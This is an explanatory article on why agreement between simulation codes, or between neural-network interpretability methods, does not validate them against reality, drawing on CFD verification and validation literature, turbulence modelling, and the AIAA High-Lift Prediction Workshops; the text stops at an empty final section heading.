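# Agreement between codes and validation against reality, in simulation and in AI interpretability

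## Simulation codes, interpretability methods and the two ways of checking them

In computational fluid dynamics (CFD), a computer program called a code calculates the flow of a fluid, such as air over a wing, by numerically solving the equations of a physical model. Engineers can check a code's results against those of another code or against measurements of the real flow. Interpretability methods produce claims about how a neural network computes its outputs. Researchers can likewise compare one method's claim with another's or test the claim on the network. In both fields, two analyses can agree with each other and both be wrong.

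Suppose two teams use different codes to calculate the lift on the same wing and get the same number. When the wing is tested in a wind tunnel, the measured lift is lower. Both results were too high, and comparing them with each other did not reveal the error.

A milder version appears in published work. *DDES Study of Confined and Unconfined NACA Wing Sections Using Spectral Elements* (2024) reports a run of the code Nek5000 on the NACA 0012, a symmetrical wing section that serves as a NASA benchmark. The wing was set at 0, 10 and 15 degrees to the oncoming air. Nek5000 and NASA's code CFL3D used versions of the same turbulence model, and Nek5000's lift came within 1% of CFL3D's and its drag within 3%. Nek5000's results differed more from experiment, mostly in the drag, and the study attributes this to limitations of the turbulence model, especially at the steeper angles.

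### What an airflow code computes

The Navier-Stokes equations express the conservation of mass, momentum and energy in a moving fluid. Nobody can solve them by hand for the flow around a real wing, so programmers replace them with an approximation that a computer can solve. They divide the space around the wing into a mesh of small cells and, if the flow changes over time, divide time into short steps. The equations then become arithmetic relations between the pressure and velocity in each cell and those in its neighbours. The computer starts with rough guesses for these values and corrects them repeatedly until they hardly change. Adding up the pressure and friction over the wing's surface then gives the lift and drag.

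*Development and Use of Engineering Standards for Computational Fluid Dynamics* (Lee, Ghia and colleagues, 2016) gives each of these stages its own name. The equations are the mathematical model, and their approximate version is the computational model. The code is the software that implements the computational model, and a simulation is one run of the code.

Air moving past a wing at flight speed breaks up into turbulent eddies, some of them far smaller than any practical mesh cell. According to Ansys' *Definition of Errors in CFD Simulations*, a software vendor's manual, solving the exact equations for all of them would take too much computing, so most codes use an empirical turbulence model instead. In the Reynolds-averaged Navier-Stokes (RANS) method, the code computes only the average flow and the model represents the turbulence. A scale-resolving simulation computes the larger eddies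 directly in at least part of the flow, which takes much more computing. Both methods depend on an assumption about physics that the engineer makes before running the code.

How much that assumption matters depends on the airflow. Lift is the force at right angles to the oncoming air. Engineers usually express it as a lift coefficient, a number without units that removes the effects of wing size, air density and speed. The angle of attack is the angle between the wing's chord (the straight line from its front edge to its back edge) and the direction of flight. Lift varies almost linearly with this angle up to about 10 degrees, according to NASA's *Effects of Inclination on Lift Interactive*. For a thin wing section at subsonic speed, the coefficient is 2π times the angle in radians, or about 1.1 at 10 degrees.

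At steeper angles the simple rule fails. Air sticks to the wing's surface and forms a thin layer called the boundary layer, and the flow outside follows the edge of this layer as if it were the wing. When the layer lifts off the surface, which engineers call flow separation, the air in effect flows around a different shape. Lift can then drop abruptly, which is called a stall. NASA describes the stall point as very difficult to predict mathematically, and engineers usually use wind tunnels to find it. RANS models are also sensitive in separated flow. The AIAA High Lift Prediction Workshop's *HLPW5 Overall Summary* (2024) describes a test case in which the air speeds from different codes generally agreed, but their turbulence values differed more closer to separation.

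### Verification, validation and calibration

The standard terms for the two kinds of check come from the *Guide for the Verification and Validation of Computational Fluid Dynamics Simulations* (1998), published by the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA). It defines verification as establishing that "a model implementation accurately represents the developer's conceptual description of the model" and the model's solution. Validation means finding out how accurately a model represents the real world, given the uses it is meant for. Patrick Roache, who wrote a textbook on the subject, defines them more briefly. He calls verification "solving the equations right" and validation "solving the right equations", as quoted in *Verification and validation in computational solid mechanics and the ASME Standards Committee* (Schwer, 2005).

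Schwer's example is a wing that bends under a steady load. An engineer decides that a simple beam theory is adequate and writes a program based on it. To verify the program, the engineer runs it on beam problems with known answers. Even if the program gets every answer right, a real wing, with its complicated cross-section, may not bend as the theory predicts. To find out, someone has to build a physical model of the wing, load it and measure how it bends.

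Verification has two parts, which Roache (2008) keeps separate in *Validation*. Code verification establishes that the program can solve its equations correctly, ideally by testing it on a problem with an exact solution. Solution verification estimates the error in a particular calculation whose exact answer is unknown. The usual technique is to refine the mesh and see how much the result changes. If the error shrinks with the square of the mesh spacing, halving the spacing cuts it to a quarter, so the error remaining on the finer mesh is about a third of the change between the two runs. A lift coefficient that went from 1.560 to 1.590 would then be converging to about 1.600. AIAA treats this kind of refinement as the most important part of verification testing and lists four main sources of error: a mesh that is too coarse, time steps that are too long, iterations that stop too early, and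 programming mistakes.

All of this can be done perfectly with a bad model. Roache points out that programmers could implement a physically meaningless turbulence model without a mistake, refine the mesh until the numerical error was tiny, and still get a flow that is very different from the real one. He holds that a model can't be validated without experimental data.

Software engineers use "verification" and "validation" in another sense, which matters here because AI research is close to software engineering. Oberkampf and Trucano (2002) note in *Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics* that the IEEE, the electrical and electronics engineers' institute, defines validation as testing a program for compliance with its specified requirements, with no mention of the real world. Here validation always has the AIAA meaning.

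Calibration is easily mistaken for validation because both compare a model with experimental data. The NPARC Alliance's *Glossary of Verification and Validation Terms*, which reproduces the AIAA wording, defines calibration as the adjustment of numerical or physical parameters in the model to improve agreement with experiment. This is a legitimate practice, since turbulence models contain constants that no theory supplies and that engineers must set. But the resulting agreement comes from the tuning, and the glossary warns that a code tuned to one class of problems may become less general. Roache argues that only data not used in the tuning can validate the tuned model, though he grants that a model that matches many measurements with only a few adjustable constants is already fairly convincing.

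Engineers can also tune a simulation without changing its physics. Lee and colleagues describe a common practice of refining or coarsening the mesh until the results agree with the experiment and then claiming validation, although this is calibration of the mesh.

### Where the error in a result comes from

Why a mesh can do this becomes clear once the total error is in pieces. Hugh Coleman chaired the committee that wrote a standard on the subject for the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), and Coleman, in *An Overview of ASME V&V 20*, sets out the accounting. Call the simulation's result *S* and the experimental value *D*. The simulation differs from the truth by the sum of three errors:

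- Model error is the difference between the exact solution of the equations and what happens in reality. A poor turbulence model belongs here.
- Input error comes from wrong values fed into the simulation, such as the wrong air speed or a wing shape that differs from the wing in the tunnel.
- Numerical error is the difference between the computed result and the exact solution of the code's own equations.

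The experiment has an error too, because instruments drift and tunnels are imperfect. Subtract one value from the other, and the unknown truth drops out:

$$S - D = \delta_{model} + \delta_{input} + \delta_{num} - \delta_{D}$$

Sources divide these terms differently. Oberkampf and Trucano, for instance, count input errors as part of the modelling term. Verification addresses the numerical term. Validation mostly tries to estimate the modelling term, which nobody can observe directly, by measuring the left-hand side of the equation and estimating everything else on the right.

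Each error has a sign, so errors can cancel. If a coarse mesh makes the lift coefficient 0.05 too low and the turbulence model makes it 0.05 too high, the simulation matches the wind tunnel exactly, and a finer mesh would make the match worse. For this reason, Oberkampf and Trucano insist that a zero difference between simulation and experiment does not show that each error is zero, and they want verification done before anyone compares the code with an experiment. Cancellation also lets engineers calibrate a mesh by using one error to hide another.

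Now replace the experiment with a second code. The truth drops out again, and what remains is the difference between the two codes' errors, term by term:

$$S_A - S_B = (\delta_{model,A} - \delta_{model,B}) + (\delta_{input,A} - \delta_{input,B}) + (\delta_{num,A} - \delta_{num,B})$$

If both codes solve the same equations with the same turbulence model, the first bracket is zero however bad that model is. If both teams also took the wing's shape from the same faulty drawing, the second bracket is zero too, and only the numerical errors are left. As a made-up example, suppose the true lift coefficient is 1.50, the shared turbulence model adds 0.10, and the numerical errors are +0.010 in one code and −0.005 in the other. The codes then give 1.610 and 1.595, which differ by about 1% even though both are more than 6% too high.

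Two codes can agree and both be wrong even if their physics is not identical. If their model errors have a shared part and a part specific to each code, the shared part cancels in the comparison and only the specific parts remain. A large difference between the codes therefore proves that at least one of them is wrong, but the shared error could be any size even when the codes agree closely.

Engineers also use this cancellation in design. The NPARC Alliance's *Overview of CFD Verification and Validation* describes how a designer who already knows the performance of a baseline design can estimate the effect of a change by simulating both versions and subtracting the results. Part of the error in the two runs cancels, so the estimated change can be more accurate than either run on its own. This helps when comparing designs, but subtraction also removes the shared error that someone checking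 whether the code is right may need to find.

### Reading a neural network

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a picture, into numbers and passes them through many layers of simple arithmetic. The intermediate values it computes for a given input are its activations. Anyone with access to the network can read them all, but they are unlabeled, and interpretability is the attempt to explain what they do.

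Three families of interpretability methods recur. Input attribution scores each part of the input, such as each word, by its contribution to the output. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a chosen property, such as the tense of a sentence, from the activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to reconstruct the activations from a large set of components, only a few of which are active at once, in the hope that each component corresponds to something a person can recognise. In an intervention, by contrast, the researcher changes the network's inputs or internal values and observes how the output responds. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it accurately represents what the model does.

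The vocabulary of simulation carries over fairly well to interpretability. A researcher can verify an attribution program by checking that it computes the scores its formula prescribes. This check doesn't detect the equivalent of model error, a mistaken premise about how networks hold and use information, which several methods may share. Validation checks a claim against a referent, which is something outside the analysis. Engineers already use the word. SimTK's *Calibration*, a glossary page, quotes a NASA standard in which calibration improves a model's agreement with "a referent", not specifically with experimental data. The referent for a wing simulation is a measurement of real air, and for an interpretability claim it can be the network's response to an intervention.

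Several interpretability methods can agree on an account of a network without anyone having tested that account against the network. For example, in a network that sorts film reviews into favourable and unfavourable ones, attribution might give high scores to words like "dreadful", a probe might read from the activations whether a review contains such words, and a sparse autoencoder might find a component that is active on them. These results all fit the account that the network decides by counting harsh words. The three methods work from the network's own values, whereas a CFD code never takes in real air. But the values used to form the account can't also test it, just as the measurements used to calibrate a turbulence model can't test that model. To test the account, a researcher would have to work out what it predicts for a new case, such as that a warm review with three harsh words added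 will be classified as unfavourable, and then run the network on that case.

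## What a comparison of two codes can establish

Engineers often have a second code to hand when they have no measurement, and some systems can never be tested in realistic conditions. Oberkampf and Trucano (2007), in *Verification and Validation Benchmarks*, mention the long-term storage of nuclear waste and a nuclear weapon in a transport accident. Both worked at Sandia National Laboratories, whose codes serve the US nuclear weapons programme. Four years earlier they and a colleague had examined what a second code is good for. Trucano, Pilch and Oberkampf, in *On the role of code comparisons in verification and validation*, set out what they called the Code Comparison Principle:

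$$|Code_1 - Truth| \le |Code_1 - Code_2| + |Code_2 - Truth|$$

The bars mean the size of a difference, ignoring its sign. The left side is the first code's error, which the engineer wants to know. The first term on the right is the gap between the two codes, which anyone with both results can calculate. The last term is the second code's error. The inequality always holds, for the same reason that going from one town to another through a third is never shorter than going in a straight line.

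In verification, "truth" means the correct solution of the equations, and in validation it means experimental data.

In an invented example, two codes calculate the lift coefficient of an airliner's wing with its flaps out for landing as 2.40 and 2.42, and the real value is 2.52. The first code's error is 0.12, which is the gap of 0.02 between the codes plus the second code's error of 0.10. An engineer who has only the two codes can see the gap but not the first code's error, which is six times as large. The gap would be the same if the real value were 2.41 or 3.00.

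The gap between the two codes becomes useful once there is a known limit on the second code's error. If other tests had shown that the second code was within 0.01 of the truth for this wing, the gap of 0.02 would mean that the first code was off by at most 0.03. All the assurance about the first code's accuracy would then come from the tests on the second code, by way of the comparison.

### Why disagreement is more informative

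The same reasoning also puts a limit on the gap:

$$|Code_1 - Code_2| \le |Code_1 - Truth| + |Code_2 - Truth|$$

Suppose the codes give 2.40 and 2.60. Their errors must add up to at least 0.20, so at least one code is wrong by 0.10 or more, but the comparison can't show which. If the true value is 2.50, each code is off by 0.10. If it is 2.40, the first code is right and the second is off by 0.20. If it is 2.80, both are too low, and the second is closer.

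The worse of two codes is wrong by at least half the difference between their results, but that difference doesn't limit how large either error can be. Adding more codes doesn't change this. The worst of ten codes is wrong by at least half the difference between the highest and lowest results, but ten results within 0.02 of each other can still all be 0.10 too low.

This argument needs both codes to be aiming at the same truth. In validation they are, provided that both teams simulate the same experiment. In verification they are only if both codes solve the same equations. If the equations differ, each code has its own correct solution, and the gap picks up an extra term:

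$$Code_1 - Code_2 = (Code_1 - Truth_1) - (Code_2 - Truth_2) + (Truth_1 - Truth_2)$$

Two flawless codes can disagree if they solve different equations. Oberkampf and Trucano give the example of the Blasius solution for smooth flow along a flat plate. It rests on a simplified version of the Navier-Stokes equations that applies to thin boundary layers, so a code that solves the full equations shouldn't reproduce it exactly. If the code's result differs slightly from the Blasius solution, nobody can tell whether the simplification or a programming mistake caused the difference.

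Giving two large codes the same problem is hard in practice. The National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) calls this one of the significant challenges of comparing codes, because codes tend to differ in which physical effects they include and how they include them.

### The dilemma

Trucano and colleagues use the inequality to argue that agreement with a second code is a poor reason to trust the first. Their argument can be laid out in four steps:

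1. Agreement limits the first code's error only if the second code's error on the same problem is small.
2. Engineers can find out whether it is small only by testing the second code properly, which means against known solutions in verification and against experiments in validation.
3. If someone has done this, the engineers should run the same tests on the first code. The tests measure its error directly, and the comparison is unnecessary.
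4. If nobody has done this, the last term of the inequality is unknown and the comparison settles nothing.

The situation in the fourth step is realistic. Oberkampf and Trucano report that two commercial codes for solid mechanics, ANSYS and ABAQUS, each came with roughly 270 documented verification tests, but they found no comparably extensive set for the commercial CFD codes they examined. They also cite Abanto and colleagues, who ran three unnamed commercial CFD codes on fairly simple verification problems and got poor results. That was the position in 2007, and vendors may have improved since, but an engineer who picks a well-known code as the reference still can't assume that its error is small.

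The third step is easier to dispute. Exact solutions exist only for simplified physics and simple shapes, so the problem the engineer cares about may not have one. But someone may have solved that problem very carefully and published the result with an estimate of its error. Other teams could then compare their codes with that solution.

In 2007, Oberkampf and Trucano called code-to-code comparisons "of limited value" unless the reference solution meets highly demanding requirements. Whoever produces it should compute it on at least three meshes, estimate the remaining numerical error, and check that the error shrinks at the rate theory predicts. If the flow changes over time, they should do the same with at least three time-step sizes. They should also publish the mesh and describe every numerical method they used. A reference of this kind provides a numerical estimate of the last term of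 the inequality, which a code's good reputation can't provide.

Some published benchmarks fall short of this. In the driven-cavity problem, fluid fills a square box whose lid slides sideways at a constant speed. At the two corners where the lid meets a fixed wall, the fluid's speed has to jump from the lid's speed to zero. This jump, called a singularity, can spread errors through the rest of the solution. Prabhakar and Reddy removed both jumps by varying the lid's speed near the corners, and stated that their calculation would not have converged otherwise. Oberkampf and Trucano knew of no earlier solution that had removed them, and were "highly suspicious" of the accuracy of all the earlier ones. They did not show that those solutions were wrong, but a new code that matched one of them would have matched a reference of doubtful accuracy.

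The fourth step is also too strong if it covers disagreement. When two untested codes differ by 0.20, the engineer learns that at least one of them needs repair. The dilemma is a full objection only to treating agreement as proof. Whether agreement can still make a result more probable is a separate question that depends on what the codes have in common.

### Using a code in place of an experiment

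Trucano and colleagues reject code comparison for validation as "improper and dangerous". Besides the dilemma, they object that a reference code hides the uncertainty of the experiment behind it.

Suppose a wind tunnel test gives a lift coefficient of 2.52 ± 0.03. One code gives 2.50, which is inside that range, and its users call it validated. A second team has no access to the tunnel data, so it compares its own result of 2.47 with the first code's 2.50 and finds a difference of 0.03. The difference from the measurement is 0.05, and since the true value could lie anywhere from 2.49 to 2.55, the team's error could be as small as 0.02 or as large as 0.08. The team can't recover the measurement's uncertainty from the first code's result, which is a single number.

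According to Oberkampf and Trucano, the US Department of Defense has to assess systems that combine physical processes, computer control and people. It therefore accepts expert opinion and "well-founded results from other computer simulations", as well as experiments, as part of a comparison with the real world. This is understandable where a full experiment is impossible. But if no experiment has established the other simulation's error, the inequality puts no limit on how far both simulations are from reality.

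### What a second code is still good for

Trucano and colleagues accept some uses of code comparison, such as finding gross faults. If a new code gives a lift coefficient of 1.2 where an established code gives 2.4, at least one of them is wrong by 0.6 or more, and a programmer might start by looking for a missing factor of two. This use relies on disagreement, so it works even if nobody has tested the established code thoroughly.

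Calibrating one code to another can also be acceptable. A designer who needs thousands of runs may tune a fast, simple code until it reproduces the results of a slow, detailed one, then use the fast code for similar designs. The fast code takes on the slow code's errors, so their agreement is not evidence that either is right.

The third accepted use is to explore uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge. An engineer who doesn't know which of three turbulence models suits a wing can run all three. If they give 2.35, 2.42 and 2.50, the choice of model changes the answer by up to 0.15. The real value may still lie outside that range, as it does here, at 2.52, because the spread can't account for a mistake that all three models share.

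### The place of comparison in verification

Trucano and colleagues are less critical of comparing codes for verification. They grant that it may have some benefit and describe a minimum procedure for getting it, but say that better verification tests exist and should come first.

Oberkampf and Trucano put the method of manufactured solutions at the top of their list of such tests. The tester picks an answer first and then changes the problem to fit it. Take a much simplified flow equation,

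$$u\,\frac{du}{dx} = \nu\,\frac{d^2u}{dx^2}$$

where *u* is the speed of the fluid, *x* is position and *ν* is viscosity. The tester chooses *u* = sin *x*. Substituting it gives sin *x* cos *x* on the left and −*ν* sin *x* on the right, which are not equal. The tester therefore adds a source term, sin *x* cos *x* + *ν* sin *x*, to the right-hand side, and sin *x* becomes the exact solution of the altered equation. No real fluid has this source term. That doesn't matter, because verification concerns only whether the code solves the equations it is given.

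The tester then runs the code on finer and finer meshes and measures how fast the error shrinks. If halving the mesh spacing takes the error from *e*₁ to *e*₂, the observed order of convergence is

$$p = \frac{\ln(e_1/e_2)}{\ln 2}$$

If halving the mesh spacing reduces the error from 0.040 to 0.010, the observed order is 2. If the error falls only to 0.020, the order is 1. For a numerical method that should have order 2, the second result points to a fault, such as a programming mistake or a mesh that is still too coarse. Someone who only compared the code's output with another code's might see two similar numbers and miss the fault. Oberkampf and Howell (2020) describe the observed order as more informative than the common practice of comparing results with benchmark solutions.

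The NPARC Alliance's *Verification Assessment*, a NASA web page last updated in February 2021, takes a milder view of code comparison. It lists comparing two codes as a "potentially useful" method of verification and adds that the comparison is stronger when the codes use different numerical methods. It also warns that verification is "not a democratic activity", since the other code may be the inaccurate one.

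Comparing codes that use different numerical methods can reveal errors that codes with the same method share. Suppose the exact solution of the equations is 2.50. Two codes that use the same method on the same mesh may both give 2.46, because they make the same numerical error. A third code with a different method might give 2.49, and the engineers would see from the gap of 0.03 that there was a problem. If codes with very different methods all gave 2.50, they would be less likely to share a numerical error, although they could still share a mistake in the input.

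This reasoning works for verification because the correct answer is defined as the solution of the equations that the codes share. In validation, those equations are in doubt. If the codes share a turbulence model, its error cancels in the comparison even when their numerical methods differ. Engineers who test whether codes implement a turbulence model correctly look for close agreement between codes on fine meshes. Such agreement is good evidence that the codes are programmed correctly, but it is no evidence that the model is right.

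On verification, the Sandia and NASA positions are closer than their wording suggests. Oberkampf and Trucano themselves recommend some comparisons between methods. They write that solving a problem with a singularity by two markedly different numerical methods adds credence to the result. They also advise testers to derive the source terms for manufactured solutions with two separate algebra programs. They caution that the programs must be unrelated, because MATLAB and Maple, though made by different companies, used the same core for symbolic algebra at the time. A fault in that core could have produced the same wrong formula in both.

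The National Research Council also accepts that comparing codes can give valuable information under certain conditions, but it uses the word "verification" more strictly and does not apply it to these comparisons, partly because engineers often can't verify the reference codes either. Ideally, it says, the reference solution should come from a distinct numerical technique that controls its own error.

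Professional guidance also favours other tests. AIAA's 1998 guide, as Oberkampf and Trucano summarise it, ranks reference solutions by accuracy. Analytical solutions, which are worked out mathematically, come first. Next come highly accurate numerical solutions of ordinary differential equations, which involve a single variable such as distance. Numerical solutions of partial differential equations, which involve several variables, come last. The Navier-Stokes equations are in this last group, so even a very careful solution from another CFD code ranks lowest. AIAA describes the guide as a set of guidelines, not a standard. In 2021 it added a recommended practice, *Code Verification in Computational Fluid Dynamics*.

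ASME's equivalent for solid mechanics is the *Standard for Verification and Validation in Computational Solid Mechanics* (2019), which it reaffirmed in 2025. ASME's worked example, *An Illustration of the Concepts of Verification and Validation in Computational Solid Mechanics* (2012), outlines three steps that don't require a second code. Engineers verify the code against an analytical solution, verify the calculation by refining the mesh, and validate the model with experiments.

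## How independent airflow codes come to the same wrong answer

Most codes for airflow around aircraft use the RANS method, and most of those use the same turbulence model or a close variant of it. Different organisations wrote these codes, using different numerical methods, so their programming mistakes and mesh errors are unlikely to match. But if the turbulence model is wrong, all of these codes will share the error.

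### What averaging leaves out

Near a wing, the velocity of the air at any fixed point fluctuates rapidly. RANS splits it into an average and a fluctuation. Write *u* for the speed along the surface and *v* for the speed away from it, *U* and *V* for their averages, and *u*′ and *v*′ for the fluctuations. The Navier-Stokes equations multiply velocities together, because moving air carries its own momentum along, and averaging a product gives an extra term:

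$$\overline{uv} = UV + \overline{u'v'}$$

The bar means an average over time. Suppose that half the time the air at some point moves at 9 m/s along the surface and 1 m/s away from it, and the other half at 11 m/s along the surface and 1 m/s towards it. Then *U* is 10, *V* is 0 and *UV* is 0. The average of *uv* is (9 − 11)/2, so the extra term is −1. A perfectly steady stream at 10 m/s along the surface has the same *U* and *V* but an extra term of zero, so nobody can work out the extra term from *U* and *V* alone.

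In the example, slow air moves away from the surface and fast air moves towards it. This carries momentum towards the surface and acts on the average flow like added friction. Engineers call such effects Reynolds stresses, and a three-dimensional flow has six of them. Engineers can derive equations for the stresses, but these contain averages of three fluctuations multiplied together. The equations for those averages contain averages of four, and so on, so engineers have to make an assumption to end the chain.

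### The eddy-viscosity assumption

The usual assumption goes back to the French physicist Joseph Boussinesq, who proposed in 1877 that turbulent eddies mix momentum much as molecules do in ordinary viscosity, only more strongly. For flow along a surface, the Boussinesq hypothesis is

$$-\overline{u'v'} = \nu_t\,\frac{dU}{dy}$$

where *y* is the distance from the surface and *ν*ₜ is the eddy viscosity. If the average speed in the example rises by 100 m/s per metre of height, the eddy viscosity is 0.01 m²/s, several hundred times the ordinary viscosity of air. In three dimensions the hypothesis becomes

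$$-\overline{u_i'u_j'} = \nu_t\left(\frac{\partial U_i}{\partial x_j}+\frac{\partial U_j}{\partial x_i}\right)-\frac{2}{3}k\,\delta_{ij}$$

Here *i* and *j* each stand for any of the three directions, *k* is the kinetic energy of the fluctuations per unit mass, and *δ* is 1 when *i* and *j* are the same direction and 0 otherwise. The formula replaces six unknown stresses with one main unknown, the eddy viscosity, but the code still needs a value for it at every point.

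The Spalart-Allmaras (SA) model, which Philippe Spalart and Steven Allmaras published in the early 1990s, computes that value from one more equation. In its basic form, the equation is

$$\frac{D\tilde\nu}{Dt} = c_{b1}\tilde S\tilde\nu - c_{w1}f_w\left(\frac{\tilde\nu}{d}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{\sigma}\left[\nabla\cdot\big((\nu+\tilde\nu)\nabla\tilde\nu\big)+c_{b2}|\nabla\tilde\nu|^2\right]$$

*ν̃* stands in for the eddy viscosity and nearly equals it except very close to a surface. The left side is the change in *ν̃* as a small parcel of air moves with the average flow. The first term on the right creates eddy viscosity where the average flow is rotating, at a rate measured by *S̃*. The second removes it near surfaces, where *d*, the distance to the nearest one, is small. The bracket spreads it into the neighbouring air. Theory doesn't fix the constants, so Spalart and Allmaras chose them to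 fit simple flows such as wakes and the boundary layer on a flat plate.

The High-Lift Prediction Workshop's *Fixed-Grid Reynolds-Averaged Navier-Stokes (RANS) Technical Focus Group (TFG)* (2024) gives an idea of how widely engineers share this model. Teams from ten countries submitted 224 sets of RANS results on fixed meshes. Of these, 150 used SA with at most small changes, 32 used a version with corrections for rotation and for the Boussinesq hypothesis, and only 42 used anything else.

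### Where the assumption fails

One known failure occurs in the corner where an aircraft's wing meets its body. If the average flow runs straight along the corner, the formula makes the sideways and vertical fluctuations equally strong. In reality, each surface damps the fluctuations at right angles to it more than the others, so the two strengths differ from place to place. Rumsey explains in *High-Lift Prediction Workshops*, a 2024 retrospective, that this difference can drive a swirling motion deep in the corner, which makes the flow less likely to separate. A code that uses the plain hypothesis has no source for that swirl, however fine its mesh. Engineers have largely fixed this defect with nonlinear models, which add terms to the formula.

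Separated flow is harder to model than attached flow. In an attached boundary layer, the eddies are roughly in balance with the average flow around them, so a formula can predict the stress at a point well from how the average speed changes there. When the layer separates, air near the surface moves backwards while faster air streams over it. Large eddies form between the two and drift downstream, so the stress at a point depends partly on what happened upstream. The SA equation carries eddy viscosity along with the flow, but the stress still responds immediately to any local change in the average speed.

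Engineers have tried improved models on the workshop wings, including ones that handle corners and vortices better. Rumsey reports that these typically did no better than the simple models. He thinks this is probably because they are no better at separated flow, which dominates on these wings. He leaves open whether RANS has reached a limit here that no new model will overcome.

### The workshops and their other shared premises

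Since 2010 the AIAA has run a series of High-Lift Prediction Workshops, which test how well codes predict the flow over an airliner's wing at take-off and landing, when pilots extend slats from the front edge of the wing and flaps from the back edge. The organisers give every team the same aircraft shape and flow conditions, then compare the results with one another and, where measurements exist, with wind-tunnel data. The workshops can therefore show whether codes that agree with one another are also accurate.

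The teams share more than a turbulence model, because the organisers also tell them what to simplify. Rumsey, Slotnick and Woeber, in *HLPW-4/GMGW-3*, their summary of the fourth workshop, list three such instructions for the main cases:

- Teams treated the air next to every surface as turbulent from the start, although real air usually begins smooth at the front of a wing and becomes turbulent further back. In the tunnel, experimenters had stuck small dots on parts of the model to trigger turbulence there.
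- Most teams simulated an aircraft in open air. The tunnel model was half an aircraft standing on the tunnel floor, and the experimenters had corrected its measurements for the walls.
- Everyone used the wing's designed shape, without measuring or calculating how it bent under load.

None of these is obviously fatal. Rumsey notes that the tunnel models are fairly stiff and that analyses have found bending to have little effect, though the effect is probably largest near maximum lift.

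An earlier premise, that some parts of the wing could be left out of the mesh, did turn out to be wrong. Most meshes at the first workshop omitted the brackets that hold the slats and the fairings that cover the flap mechanisms. Tunnel images at the second workshop, in 2013, showed that near the stall the slat brackets cause wedges of separated flow on the wing behind them. In most simulations without brackets, lift kept rising well past the angle at which the real wing stalled.

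### Codes with the same model can disagree

Two codes described as using the SA model should give the same answer on a fine enough mesh. The organisers of the third workshop, in 2017, tested this on the wake behind a simple two-dimensional wing section. They compared each code's drag, and its lowest air speed at one place in the wake, with results from two reference codes. According to Rumsey, only 6 of the 19 codes agreed almost perfectly. Similar mismatches at the previous workshop had probably come from programming mistakes or nonstandard versions of the model.

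By the fourth workshop, in January 2022, nearly every code passed the test, which this time used a two-dimensional wing section with a slat and a flap. Rumsey and colleagues found that all but two submissions acceptably approached the benchmark solution as the mesh became finer. One of the failures probably came from a setting that lowered the code's numerical accuracy. Rumsey and colleagues treat a match with the benchmark as necessary but not sufficient, for the same reason that agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement under the Code Comparison Principle.

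The main test, which was much harder, used the high-lift version of NASA's Common Research Model, a public airliner shape, in its landing configuration with an engine under the wing. Experimenters had tested a one-tenth-scale model of half the aircraft in the QinetiQ wind tunnel in Britain in 2019. For the workshop, 44 groups submitted 184 data sets, up from 21 groups and 39 data sets in 2010.

Passing the two-dimensional test did little to make the codes agree on this aircraft. At an angle of attack of 7.05 degrees, far from the stall, the organisers removed the SA results from codes that had not passed. This eliminated only three solutions, and the rest clustered only slightly more tightly. As the meshes became finer, the remaining fixed-mesh results seemed to approach lift coefficients ranging from about 1.73 to 1.77.

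Rumsey and colleagues attribute most of the remaining difference to meshes that were still too coarse, along with some calculations that had not settled. They tracked the lift during 17 RANS-based calculations at 19.57 degrees, close to maximum lift. Eight had settled to a steady value, six were oscillating around an average, and three had not settled enough.

### Better meshes bring the codes together

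To measure how far apart the results were, the organisers defined scatter as

$$\text{scatter} = 2K\hat\sigma, \qquad K=\sqrt{3}$$

where *σ̂* is the standard deviation of the submitted lift coefficients. This is about 3.5 standard deviations. If the results were spread evenly over some range, it would equal the full width of the range.

Near maximum lift, the scatter in lift coefficient among RANS results on fixed meshes was about 0.68, more than a quarter of the measured value of about 2.52. The scatter was about 0.6 at the third workshop, which used a different aircraft, so having more verified codes had not reduced it.

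Some RANS teams used adaptive meshes instead. On a fixed mesh, somebody decides in advance where the small cells go. With adaptation, the computer solves the flow, estimates where the numerical error is largest, puts smaller cells there and solves again. Boeing, NASA, the French institute INRIA, Istanbul Technical University and the University of Tennessee submitted adapted results for this case. They used different codes, but the scatter in their results was only about 0.15.

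So most of the disagreement among the fixed-mesh results was numerical, and better numerical methods removed most of it. That is a success in verification, but an engineer without wind-tunnel data might also have taken the closer agreement as a sign that the codes now predicted the aircraft's behavior correctly.

### The right lift with the wrong flow

Besides measuring total lift in the tunnel, the experimenters had coated the model with oil, which the air drew into streaks that showed where the flow was attached and where it had separated. At 19.57 degrees, the oil on the outer part of the wing showed several wedges of separated flow behind the slat brackets.

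The adapted RANS results all showed too much separation there. Rumsey and colleagues cite a Boeing solution with a lift coefficient of 2.53, a "fortuitously good" match within half a per cent of the measurement. The simulated wing lost lift where the false separation was and gained too much elsewhere, so the total was almost right.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the outer wing actually contributes 0.90 to the lift and the rest of the aircraft 1.62, for a total of 2.52. A simulation that gives 0.80 and 1.73 is too low by 0.10 for the outer wing and too high by 0.11 for the rest, but its total of 2.53 is off by only 0.01 because the errors nearly cancel.

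These are the lift coefficients and outer-wing flow that Rumsey and colleagues report for several simulations at this angle:

| Result | Lift coefficient | Flow on the outer wing |
|---|---|---|
| Wind tunnel | about 2.52 | several wedges of separation |
| RANS, adapted mesh | 2.53 | too much separation |
| RANS, fixed mesh of 388 million points | 2.56 | broadly similar to the tunnel |
| RANS, fixed mesh of 550 million points | 2.51 | massive separation |
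| Hybrid scale-resolving simulation | 2.53 | closer to the tunnel |
| Wall-modelled scale-resolving simulation | 2.54 | closer to the tunnel |

One team at NASA's Ames Research Center produced both fixed-mesh results, using the same code and the SA model. On the coarser mesh, the flow pattern looked roughly right. On the finer mesh, where the numerical error should be smaller, the false separation appeared, as it had for other teams, but the lift coefficient moved closer to the measured value. Someone who looked only at lift would have concluded that refining the mesh had improved the simulation. Numerical error on the coarser mesh had probably been hiding part of the model's error.

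The workshop also produced a result that looks like calibration. Near maximum lift, all but one of the RANS results on the full aircraft that matched the measured lift well used the SA model. The exception used the shear stress transport (SST) model, another eddy-viscosity model, with one of its constants raised from 0.31 to 1.0. The standard SST model tends to predict too much separation and too little lift, and changing a constant can correct the total lift without improving the underlying physics.

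The pitching moment, the tendency of the air forces to tip the nose up or down, can reveal errors in how a simulation distributes lift. The outer part of a swept wing sits further back than the inner part, so if a simulation puts too little lift on the outer part and too much further forward, the nose tips up more than it should. Near maximum lift, RANS codes were unreliable for both pitching moment and lift.

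### When subtraction doesn't help

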